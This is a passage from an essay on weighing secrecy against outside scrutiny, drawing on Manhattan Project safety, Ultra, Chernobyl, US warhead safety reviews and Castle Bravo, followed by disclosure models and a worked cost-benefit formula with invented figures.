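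The staff obeyed after hearing the explanation. They also set up small groups to do their own calculations, and the engineers began to redesign the plant.

Feynman, who liked a good story, told this one long afterwards, and Segrè remembered the visit differently. Segrè said Oppenheimer sent him and a chemist, Richard Dodson, to Oak Ridge to look for places where uranium might accumulate. If so, somebody at Los Alamos had already thought of the danger, and its discovery owed less to luck than Feynman's story suggests. But Segrè also blamed compartmentalization for the local chemists' failure to consider the danger. He too found several dangerous spots, and he thought it better to stretch the secrecy rules than to risk a disaster. The two men's agreement about what the visit found is fairly convincing because they disagree about why it took place.

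Secrecy was one cause, and a shortage of fissile material was another. Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos physicist whose history of the subject appears in Schlesser (1992), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, points out that the wartime plants had to be designed before anyone had enough enriched uranium or plutonium for the necessary experiments. The shortage explains why nobody could give the designers exact limits, but not why the staff had never heard that water made the material more dangerous. Physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium-235 before the United States entered the war, so withholding it from chemists in Tennessee did not keep it from German and Soviet scientists, who already knew about it.

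The Army had a real secret to protect, because a chemist who learns that the product can sustain a chain reaction has a good idea of what it is for. But by then the Soviet Union had known for years what the Americans were trying to build, and the chemists were the people who would have died in an accidental chain reaction.

Segrè and Feynman both worked for the project, so neither was an independent reviewer. Their story is evidence that compartmentalization can stop insiders from checking one another's work, but it is only indirect evidence about what outsiders would have found. Understanding the danger was also not enough to prevent accidents. Everyone involved in the criticality experiments at Los Alamos knew the physics, yet they kept assembling nearly critical material by hand until a second fatal accident killed Louis Slotin in 1946.

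### When ignorance does little harm

Nichols defended compartmentalization partly for reasons unrelated to spies. He said a good scientist spends half his time keeping up with the rest of the field, and the Army wanted him to spend all of it on the project. At Oak Ridge, young women, who on average had not finished eighth grade, ran the electrical machines that separated uranium, and they produced more than the Berkeley scientists who had helped develop the machines. If a needle moved too far, the women turned a knob, whereas the scientists wondered why it had moved and started fiddling with the machine.

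Feynman had the opposite experience with a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain, they worked at night without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in three months. Not all of this ninefold increase in speed came from the explanation. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the group had begun to run several problems through the machines at once.

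The two cases are reasonably consistent, because a worker can keep a needle in the right place without knowing why, but usually can't improve a method or notice a danger that the instructions leave out without understanding the work. Compartmentalization probably did little harm to routine tasks, but nobody at Oak Ridge had identified handling uranium solutions as a task that needed a physicist.

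### Secrets that states did not learn

The Soviet case makes the first premise look stronger than it is because Fuchs is so well known. Exposed spies get more publicity than successful secrets, which leave historians little to write about. At least two of the Manhattan Project's secrets held.

The first was the project itself, which the Americans were hiding chiefly from Germany until 1945. As a review in The Independent notes, the Soviet Union had first-rate intelligence on American progress and Germany did not. German physicists did not work out the missing information themselves, even though they had some of the same published work. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published how to calculate the amount of uranium a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists used the paper in 1941 to work out that a bomb would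 need kilograms of uranium rather than tons. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, was still unclear about this when he heard about Hiroshima. Historians disagree about whether he had miscalculated, had not tried very hard, or had hidden what he knew. If the Germans had made a mistake, a stolen copy of the MAUD report might have corrected it.

The other secret was in the engineering. One Oak Ridge plant separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through a very fine barrier, and its pumps needed extremely tight seals. When Nichols visited Britain's version of the project in 1949, he found the chief engineer, Christopher Hinton, struggling with the seals, the barrier and leaks, the same problems the Americans had started with. British physicists had visited the American plant during the war, but none of them could tell Hinton how the parts were made. He asked Nichols why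 the Americans hadn't let in a few engineers. According to Nichols, the French would still have paid any amount for the seals and the barrier in 1965.

Nichols had helped keep that secret and was proud of it, so he may have exaggerated its value. Britain and France did build such plants, though theirs were less efficient. The Soviet Union also developed a centrifuge that eventually let countries enrich uranium without the Americans' secret barrier. According to Inference, Gernot Zippe, a captured Austrian engineer, had never seen a centrifuge when the Soviets told him to design one for separating uranium. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges but hadn't got enough enriched uranium from them. Zippe's design was orders of magnitude more efficient than the American one, and Iran's centrifuges descend from his.

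### Ultra

Allied codebreaking in the Second World War is a harder case for the asymmetry argument. *Ultra* was intelligence from high-grade enemy messages, above all those that the Germans enciphered on the Enigma machine. Thousands of people worked on it at Bletchley Park, north of London. Cairncross, who had earlier sent Moscow the MAUD report, worked there in 1942 and 1943 and passed deciphered German messages to the Soviet Union. Germany did not discover Ultra during the war, and the general public did not learn of it until the 1970s.

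The secret that Enigma had been broken had leaked to the Soviet Union but not to Germany. The Soviets had no reason to warn the Germans, because the messages concerned an army that was invading the Soviet Union. The German navy investigated several times whether the Allies were reading its ciphers, but each time its experts concluded that Enigma was safe and looked for other explanations. A rival that doesn't suspect a secret exists may never make a serious effort to steal it.

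Ultra was also valuable only while it was secret, because Germany could have changed its machines and procedures as soon as it learned that the Allies were reading its messages. The Allies needed to delay that discovery only until Germany surrendered.

Outside reviewers would have added little. A wrong solution to an Enigma message normally produces gibberish, so the codebreakers could usually tell at once whether they had succeeded. Commanders could still misread a message or act on it foolishly, and secrecy limited who could correct them. But the German navy needed independent reviewers more, because the officers responsible for its communications kept judging their own ciphers secure.

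### When reviewers are wrong or disloyal

The second premise depends on the assumption that reviewers are useful. In the winter of 1943–44, the Americans asked British scientists to review their plans for the gas separation plant. According to Nichols, the visitors spent three days in New York arguing that it could not be done. They said, among other things, that industry could not make the pumps before 1947, but the American manufacturer made them in time. The British were experts in the theory of the process, which the Americans had asked them about, but they knew much less about American factories.

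The British mission also included Fuchs. Groves had wanted to see the security record of everyone Britain sent, but the British refused, saying this would infringe their sovereignty. The question went to Roosevelt, who overruled Groves. Nichols believed that Groves would have questioned Fuchs's background. Nichols had the benefit of hindsight, but Fuchs had been a communist in Germany and the British had some information about it.

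Background checks can also keep out people who should be let in. The physicist James Franck, a Jewish refugee from Germany, could not get a clearance through the usual process, so Nichols used his own authority to grant one. Franck later led the group of project scientists who, in June 1945, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Whether or not they were right, they were the kind of internal critics a stricter system would have excluded.

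Nichols knew of no major espionage at Oak Ridge, though he added that this did not mean there had been none. In 2007 the Russian government honoured George Koval, a Soviet agent who had monitored radiation safety there during the war, a job that gave him access to much of the site. Some secrets that seemed to have been kept may therefore have leaked, and nobody counts the secrets that really were kept.

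Each additional reviewer does add a risk of leaks. That risk is small if the adversary already has the information from someone else, since a second copy would do little more than confirm the first. It is large if the adversary doesn't have the information yet. If officials at Los Alamos had known that Fuchs was spying for the Soviet Union, they could have told Oak Ridge a great deal more with little added risk.

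### Where the asymmetry is strong and where it is weak

The argument is strongest when the rival has capable scientists, a strong motive and agents already in place, and the secret is a fact or design that fits on a few sheets of paper. It also requires a serious fault and someone outside the circle who is competent to find it. The chemists at Oak Ridge could find such a fault once they knew what to look for. The argument is stronger still if no small group could use the information. In 1945, making the uranium or plutonium for a bomb took a large state's resources, so a restriction that failed against the Soviet Union had few smaller groups left to stop.

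The argument is much weaker for tacit knowledge, as Hinton found with the seals. It is also weak for a secret like Ultra, which had to last only a few years and which an adversary could make worthless after learning of it. It can fail completely if the likely misusers are small groups without spies or laboratories. Proposals for protecting AI model weights therefore set out several levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

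Holders must also judge which of these situations they are in without knowing what their rivals have. American officials guarded the design of the plutonium bomb for about four years before they discovered that Fuchs had passed it to the Soviet Union.

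## What is lost when fewer people can check

The loss from keeping reviewers out depends on what they would have found and whether anyone would have acted on it. Outsiders add to the number of people looking for faults, and because they bring different assumptions, they may see something that every insider would miss. They can also report bad news without risking their jobs, and if they publish what they find, they put pressure on managers who would prefer to leave a fault alone. A secret programme can hire more staff to look for faults, but the new staff may share the old staff's assumptions and answer to the same managers.

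### A worked example

Suppose that five of the dam firm's engineers review the planned repair to the floodgates, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a given flaw. If their chances are independent, all five miss it 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, so they catch it 67% of the time. Suppose the firm also publishes the plans and twenty outsiders read them. They know the dam less well, so each has only a 5% chance. All twenty miss the flaw 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Both groups miss it 0.33 × 0.36, or 12%, of the time, so the outsiders raise the chance of catching it by 21 percentage points, to 88%.

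The calculation changes if the insiders share a blind spot. Perhaps they all learned at the same firm that floodwater never rises above a certain level, and half of all flaws are invisible to anyone who believes this. The five engineers then catch 67% of the visible half and none of the rest, or 34% overall. With the outsiders' help, they catch 88% of the visible half, and the outsiders alone catch 64% of the other half, or 76% overall. The outsiders' contribution has doubled to 43 percentage points.

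| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | Half of flaws invisible to insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five insiders | 67% | 34% |
| Ten insiders | 89% | 45% |
| Five insiders and twenty outsiders | 88% | 76% |

The firm can keep its plans secret, hire five more engineers and do about as well as if it had published, provided its engineers have no shared blind spot. If they do have one, no number of extra engineers with the same training can raise the figure above 50%. The firm can't easily tell which case it is in, because a blind spot is something its engineers don't see.

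These figures rest on assumptions that favor the outsiders. Most published plans don't attract twenty careful readers, and with only four, the contribution in the second column falls from 43 points to 12. Outsiders may also have learned the same mistaken rule about floods at university. Some of their complaints will be wrong, as the British objections to the Oak Ridge pumps were, and the engineers will have to spend time answering them.

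A flaw that someone catches may also go unrepaired. If the managers act on only half of what the five engineers report, the 34% falls to 17%. In the Soviet nuclear industry, specialists found a serious flaw and nobody repaired it.

### What Soviet designers knew before Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. It was an RBMK, a large Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the operators had caused the accident by an improbable series of rule violations. The agency's safety advisers found this plausible, but revised their view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7. That publication includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission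 under Nikolai Shteynberg, which had compared the reactor's design with Soviet safety rules.

Two design faults mattered most. The first was that, under some conditions, extra steam in the core sped up the chain reaction, which produced more steam and sped it up further. The second was in the rods that were supposed to stop the reaction in an emergency. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the power in the lower part of the core could rise before it fell. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

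Soviet specialists had early warning of the first problem. On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing. In 1976 a ministry commission had responded to the accident by calling for more work on whether the emergency rods could cope with a surge of steam, which would be an odd response to a manufacturing defect. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the ministry commission had understood that the design was at fault. Nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real causes, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know them.

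Engineers discovered the fault in the rods in late 1983, while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl 4 itself. The reactor's scientific managers warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer's organization told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise, but it did not impose the limit or redesign the rods. According to the IAEA, many people apparently thought the conditions that would make the fault dangerous would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions occurred on the night of the accident.

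By then the operators had raised nearly all the rods. They had broken a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 should remain in the core, but they thought the rule was for keeping the power even across a very large core. Nobody had explained to them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The control room also had no gauge for the number. A computer about 50 metres away calculated it, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

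The designers therefore did not need outsiders to tell them the fault existed. Less than a month and a half after the accident, they announced the main technical remedies, including extra neutron absorbers and a limit on how far operators could raise the rods. Shteynberg's commission took this to confirm that the designers had already understood how to make the reactor safer. But they had not calculated how bad the consequences of the fault could be, and outsiders might have helped with that.

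There is some evidence that outsiders could have found the fault in the control rods. The Soviet delegation in Vienna did not mention it, but provided data on the rods' positions and the reactor's power. Some analysts who tried to reproduce the surge from these data found that steam alone did not easily account for it, so they looked for another mechanism. The first to propose the rods in public were apparently Westerners, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The analysts knew that the reactor had exploded and were looking for the reason, an advantage no reviewer would have had before the accident, but they still took only about a year to find the fault.

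### How much of the failure was secrecy

In 1992 the IAEA's advisers moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and Soviet regulation. Some of the acts they had called violations in 1986, such as running the reactor at low power, had broken no rule. The advisers still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged", and they especially criticized the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was far from its planned state. They thought the rods had probably been decisive but did not claim to be certain what had started the surge. Their broadest criticism was of a poor "safety culture" throughout the industry, from the designers to the regulators.

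Secrecy explains part of this. The false account of the Leningrad accident kept a warning from the people who most needed it. But the notice about the rods went to every RBMK plant, and nothing came of it because of poor organization. The advisers' list of broader problems includes inadequate exchange of safety information, too little independent review and a regulator unable to resist pressure for production, but it does not mention secrecy by name. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so it would not have been an independent reviewer even with access to every document.

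A more open industry had made a similar mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers at the reactor's supplier wrote memos urging the company to warn its other customers. No secrecy law prevented it from doing so, but it still had not warned them by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same error after a similar valve stuck, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, described the lost warning at length.

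The IAEA's advisers wrote that a proper independent review of the RBMK would "surely" have revealed its design faults. That is probably right, but the fault in the rods was discovered without one. The more useful part of their proposal was to require independent approval of the design and any changes to it. A reviewer with that power could have refused to let the plants run until the designers had replaced the rods.

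Publication might have had a similar effect, though less reliably. If the 1983 measurements had appeared in a journal, regulators in neighbouring countries would have had good reason to ask Moscow when it planned to fix the rods. Secrecy prevented them from asking, though nobody can say whether Moscow would have listened.

### Warnings about American warheads

The United States also had neglected warnings about the safety of its nuclear weapons, but outsiders were able to investigate them. At a House hearing in February 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories raised concerns about the arsenal. The House Armed Services Committee then appointed three physicists to investigate: Sidney Drell of Stanford University, John Foster of the aerospace company TRW, and Charles Townes of the University of California at Berkeley. It asked the Department of Energy to give them full access. All three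 had advised the government for years, and Foster had once directed the Livermore laboratory, but they no longer answered to the people who designed the weapons or the officers who used them.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the Drell Panel's report for the House Armed Services Committee, has a public part and a classified part. It deals mainly with accidents. A warhead contains ordinary explosive as well as plutonium, and if a fire or crash sets off the explosive, the blast can spread plutonium over roughly a hundred square kilometres. At worst, it might cause a nuclear explosion. The laboratories had developed better electrical safeguards and an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, but at the beginning of 1990 only about half the weapons in the arsenal had the safeguards and a quarter had the new explosive.

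The panel was most critical of the delay over the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile called SRAM-A. Bombers carried these missiles while waiting on runways, ready to take off. People inside the government had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine start, or a crash by another aircraft, might spread plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In 1980 a bomber loaded with the missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but bombers kept carrying them afterward. The wind was blowing along the aircraft during the fire, and Livermore's director later testified that a crosswind would have engulfed the missiles in flames.

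*The Washington Post* described the safety concerns in a series of articles between 23 and 29 May 1990. On 8 June, ten days after the last article, the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, announced that the missiles were coming off the alert bombers. The articles were not the only new pressure. The laboratory directors had already testified, Congress had asked for the panel at the beginning of May, and the end of the Cold War had made it easier to do without the missiles. But officials had ignored internal warnings for sixteen years, and the articles made more people aware of this.

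The panel also questioned the W88, a new warhead for the navy's Trident II missile. Its designers had chosen the more sensitive explosive in 1983 because it was lighter. The safer kind would have meant less powerful warheads, one fewer warhead per missile, or about 10% less range. The missile's eight warheads sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, so an accident while loading the missile into a submarine might set off the warheads. The navy had known all this at the time but judged the added risk insignificant. The panel thought this judgement needed another look, partly because people now better understood how uncertain such estimates were.

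Some of the uncertainty was also new to the insiders. For about three years, faster computers had let the laboratories simulate accidental explosions in three dimensions. The laboratories themselves discovered that their older two-dimensional calculations were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than anyone had believed. Outsiders with the same two-dimensional programs would have made the same mistake.

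The panel blamed much of the delay on the review process. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two existing safety groups, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who pressed a safety complaint might therefore harm his career. The panel proposed separate "Red Teams" that would look for dangers in each weapon and could take disagreements to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's supporters would have to show it was safe.

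### Where Kidder disagreed with the panel

Several members of Congress asked for Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who had argued with Hans Bethe over the *Progressive* article, to check the panel's work. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991) publicly graded every American warhead from A to D on its safety features, giving the W69 a D and the W88 a C. Kidder was not an independent reviewer, because he worked for one of the laboratories that designed the weapons, but he was willing to disagree in public with his government and three eminent colleagues.

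Kidder agreed that the W88 needed thorough examination, but thought the panel had largely overlooked the W76, the warhead of the older Trident I missile. It had the same explosive and the same arrangement around a rocket motor, and the navy had deployed far more of them. He also objected to the panel's remedies. The panel wanted every bomb and cruise missile on an aircraft to have a heat-resistant shell around its plutonium. Kidder pointed out that this would mean taking apart and rebuilding many weapons and conducting at least one nuclear test for each of five types. He preferred to stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and to keep them off aircraft that were refuelling, starting their engines or standing near busy runways. Aircraft had been involved in 84% of past accidents.

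The panel had also suggested studying designs that would keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until a crew armed the weapon. Kidder replied that the laboratories had worked on this for at least 15 years without a practical result. His argument about aircraft seems to have been the stronger one, since a rule about where to park bombers is much quicker to introduce than thousands of new parts. His inside knowledge also helped him judge which ideas the laboratories had already tried.

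Some changes followed quickly. On the panel's recommendation, the navy began attaching warheads to Trident missiles after loading the missiles into their tubes, rather than before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the destruction of nuclear artillery shells and short-range Lance missiles, and took all bombers off alert. His order was mainly a response to the end of the Cold War, but it also removed many of the least safe weapons. That December, Kidder (1991) updated the *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* and found that only three types of warhead due to stay in the arsenal would lack the safer explosive: the W76, the W88 and the W78, which the air force used on its Minuteman III missiles. He estimated that replacing all three would take 11 to 13 nuclear tests.

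The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the three warheads are still in service without the safer explosive. There are fewer W88s than the navy had planned, but that was because Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made their plutonium parts, closed abruptly in 1989 for breaking regulations. According to Scheber (2025), production ended with only about a third of the planned warheads complete. Although publicity could get a missile off a runway within days, it could not make the government redesign a warhead that the navy considered safe enough.

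Insiders already knew about most of the dangers the panel reported. The panel had the standing to repeat their warnings and the freedom to say that officials had ignored them. Kidder's point about the W76 is the clearest example of another reviewer catching an omission, in this case one made by the panel itself.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

A closed group can also check its own work well. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this was practically impossible. Oppenheimer still took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, and physicists at Los Alamos later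 returned to it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a secret report completed a year after the first test. Burning air would gain energy from fusion and lose it as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that the reaction went about as fast as possible. Even at that rate, the air would lose more energy than it gained. They concluded that a fire was unlikely to spread whatever the temperature, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental evidence.

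The physicists who reviewed the question in secret were right that a nuclear explosion could not set off a spreading reaction in the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood reached the same conclusion in a fuller analysis in the journal *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could check it. This is real evidence against the idea that secret reviews can't be trusted. But several conditions favoured this review. The group included some of the best physicists in the world, and they could settle the question with basic physics and pessimistic assumptions. Unlike an officer deciding whether to complain about a missile, they also had no reason to prefer a reassuring answer to a true one, because a mistake would have killed them and their families.

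The case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the review had missed a real danger, nobody would have survived to record the mistake. Historians can only find reviews of this kind that were right or that overestimated the danger.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years after that report, American weapon designers made a serious mistake in a secret calculation. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 5 or 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and they had assumed that the heavier kind would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons from the explosion broke it up and produced more fuel. Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995) reports the recollection of Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos, that the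 designers had missed this reaction altogether.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations, one of which the physicists got right and the other wrong. Both groups worked in secret and had excellent members, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference. It probably matters more that the physicists who studied the atmosphere assumed an unmeasured reaction was as strong as possible, while the designers of Bravo assumed another was negligible.

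An outside nuclear physicist might have questioned that assumption. Anyone could have used published data to work out that fast neutrons had enough energy to break up the heavier lithium isotope. But the outsider would first have needed to know what was in the bomb, which was one of the government's most closely guarded secrets. Someone would then have had to measure how often the reaction happened in order to predict the size of the explosion. The programme had also already consulted many of the country's leading nuclear physicists, and others with the same training might well have made the same mistake. Outsiders would probably not have corrected the estimate before the test, but they would have had some chance of doing so.

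They could more easily have questioned the plans for people living nearby. Radioactive ash from the explosion fell on the atoll of Rongelap, about 150 kilometres away, and the Americans did not evacuate the islanders until two days later. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its crew of 23, one of whom died that September. The size of the explosion made this worse, but the commanders had also gone ahead with the test after forecasters found, in the hours before it, that winds at some altitudes were blowing towards Rongelap.

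In 1946 the navy moved the people of Rongelap away before it tested two bombs at Bikini. Even on the designers' low estimate, Bravo would be more than 200 times as powerful as either, yet this time the islanders stayed. A doctor or meteorologist who knew nothing about lithium, only the expected size of the explosion and the direction of the wind, could have asked why the islanders were not moved and what would happen if the estimate was too low by half.

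After the test, outsiders did discover that the bomb was far dirtier than the public had been led to expect of a hydrogen bomb. Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*, and in 1955 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project before the war ended, used their results to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, which produces most of the radioactive material in fallout.

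## Weighing prevented misuse against lost scrutiny

The public learned about fallout from Rotblat's calculation, but any foreign physicist who read it also learned something about how the new bombs worked. Many disclosures help critics and misusers at once, so the holder of a secret has to compare the two effects.

### Earlier models

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

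| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell defenders selectively |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Military: keep secret |

Software often belongs in the open source box because attackers can try again. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire compared secret defences to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder, but later ones hear about it and walk round. Hackers can attack a popular program thousands of times with little effort, so its hidden traps soon stop working. An army, by contrast, may face only one attack on a base, and outsiders can teach it little about where to put its mines. Hidden cameras can stay secret even under repeated attacks, since an intruder can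 walk past one many times without learning that it is there.

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They modelled a race in which both sides search for weak points, the terrorists to attack them and the government to protect them. Releasing general information speeds up both searches, so it helps the government if its side finds and repairs weak points much faster. For example, two researchers used performance data from a government website to study the fingerprint checks on visitors to the United States. They found a way to evade the checks, along with a remedy that would work even if terrorists knew about it.

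Shapiro and Siegel thought the government's side usually has the advantage, because a whole society's researchers can out-think a small underground group. That seems right for most terrorists but not for a state with its own laboratories.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether an effective defence exists and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Their answers explain why the case for publishing is stronger for software flaws than for nuclear designs. In 2020, they judged that programmers could often repair a software flaw within weeks and that automatic updates could then deliver the repair to users. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs, but there was no good defence against a bomb. A centrifuge blueprint doesn't help an engineer design a better bunker. Knowing the size of the explosion and the danger from fallout might, but a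 government can release those facts without the blueprint.

Even when a defence exists, it may be hard to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe think much misuse of AI poses the same problem, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people trusting a familiar voice.

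Even for software, how flaws are disclosed matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets. This supports warning the software's maker first, but it doesn't show that the maker should never tell anyone else.

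### The comparison as a formula

These models mostly concern deliberate attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe largely set aside technology with an unsafe defect, which was the danger at Chernobyl. A fuller comparison has to count accidents as well:

*Prevented misuse* = the sum, over all actors, of *t* × (1 − *a*) × *u* × *H*

*Lost scrutiny* = *f* × (*p* − *s*) × *L*

For each actor, *t* is the chance of trying to cause harm, *a* is counterfactual availability (the chance of getting the information anyway), *u* is how much having the information adds to the chance of success, and *H* is the harm a successful attempt would do. The uplift worked out earlier for the dam's attackers is *u*(1 − *a*). In the other line, *f* is the chance that the work contains a serious flaw, and *L* is the loss if nobody fixes it in time. The chance that someone fixes it in time is *p* if the holder publishes and *s* if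 the holder keeps the work secret.

The restriction does more good than harm if prevented misuse is larger than lost scrutiny. For a typical software flaw, *a* is high and publication greatly raises the chance of a repair, so secrecy tends to do more harm than good. For a bomb design in 1960, *a* was low for most countries and *H* was enormous. Secrecy still reduced scrutiny there, as the neglected warnings about American warheads show, but reviewers could look for that kind of fault without the design being public.

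### An invented example

Suppose a chemical company has developed a process that someone could also use to make a poison. An attack with the poison would kill 1,000 people. Over the next ten years, a hostile state, a capable terrorist group and a lone novice might each attempt such an attack. All the figures are invented.

| Actor | Chance of trying (*t*) | Would learn it anyway (*a*) | Added chance of success (*u*) | Expected deaths prevented by secrecy |
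| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 50% | 90% | 10% | 5 |
| Capable group | 10% | 30% | 10% | 7 |
| Novice | 90% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.72 |
| **Total** | | | | **12.7** |

Although the group is five times less likely than the state to try, it accounts for more of the total because it is able to use the process but unlikely to discover it.

There is also a 20% chance that the process has a flaw that could release the poison from the company's own plant and kill 400 people. The chance that someone fixes the flaw in time is 85% if the company publishes and 60% if only its own staff can look. Losing outside scrutiny therefore causes 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.60) × 400 = 20 expected deaths. Since full secrecy prevents only 12.7, it results in 7.3 more expected deaths than publication.

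The company could also keep the process from the public but show it to thirty outside reviewers with security clearances, who would raise the chance of a fix to 80%. Lost scrutiny then falls to 0.2 × 0.05 × 400, or 4. Each reviewer has a 0.5% chance of leaking the process, so the chance that none of them does is 0.995³⁰, or 86%. If any leak would reach all three attackers, the company keeps 86% of the prevented misuse.

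| Choice | Deaths prevented | Deaths from lost scrutiny | Net, compared with publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full secrecy | 12.7 | 20 | −7.3 |
| Thirty cleared reviewers | 10.9 | 4 | +6.9 |

Shapiro and Siegel likewise argue that under selective release, every new holder adds some risk. With 200 reviewers, the chance of no leak would fall to 37%. Even if they were as good as the whole public at getting flaws fixed, the net gain would be only 4.7. But a reviewer who spied for the hostile state and told nobody else, as Fuchs did, would put only the state's share of 5 at risk. If every leak were like this, preventing misuse would avert 0.7 fewer deaths with the thirty reviewers, instead of 1.8 fewer.

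### Inputs that change the answer

Full secrecy loses to publication in this example, but not by much. Changing any one of these inputs would reverse the result:

| Input | Figure in the example | Full secrecy beats publication if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group's chance of trying | 10% | above about 20% |
| State's chance of learning it anyway | 90% | below about 75% |
| Number of novices | 1 | 12 or more |
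| Deaths in an attack | 1,000 | above about 1,570 |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 20% | below about 13% |
| Chance that the company's staff fix it alone | 60% | above about 69% |

One novice hardly affects the answer, but a dozen would, as would a single novice with an AI assistant that raised the added chance of success from 0.1% to a little over 1%. An argument that considers only whether a rival state already has the secret leaves out most of the table.

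Using the cleared reviewers is better than publishing as long as they raise the chance of a fix to at least 71% and each has less than about a 3.8% chance of leaking. The leak limit is easy to meet, but the 71% may be harder to reach, since the company has to choose the right people. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the managers of the fingerprint system had never considered that someone might evade it in the way the researchers found, so they never passed the data to experts who could have told them. The managers would have had no reason to put those experts on a list of thirty reviewers.

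### Probabilities that nobody knows

Nobody can measure most of these inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on how to model catastrophic risks from AI, and few methods for assigning probabilities to them. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of particular parts, provided they can list in advance how the reactor might fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI system, and failure rates can't be used to estimate what a terrorist group intends to do.

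The 12.7 is not a measurement, and a company that quoted it to a regulator would deserve some suspicion. But the company may not need a precise number. If the true figure could be anything from a third of 12.7 to three times as much, or roughly 4 to 38, it could be below or above the 20 deaths from lost scrutiny, and the company can't tell whether full secrecy is better than publication. But if the other inputs stay the same, using the thirty reviewers is the best of the three choices whenever full secrecy would prevent between about 4.6 and 115 deaths, which covers nearly all of the range.

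The formula is therefore more useful for comparing several kinds of restriction than for choosing between restricting everything and restricting nothing. The harm from reviewers' leaks is so small compared with the benefit of the flaws they get fixed that large mistakes about the attackers hardly matter, although a large mistake about the reviewers would.

### Remote catastrophes

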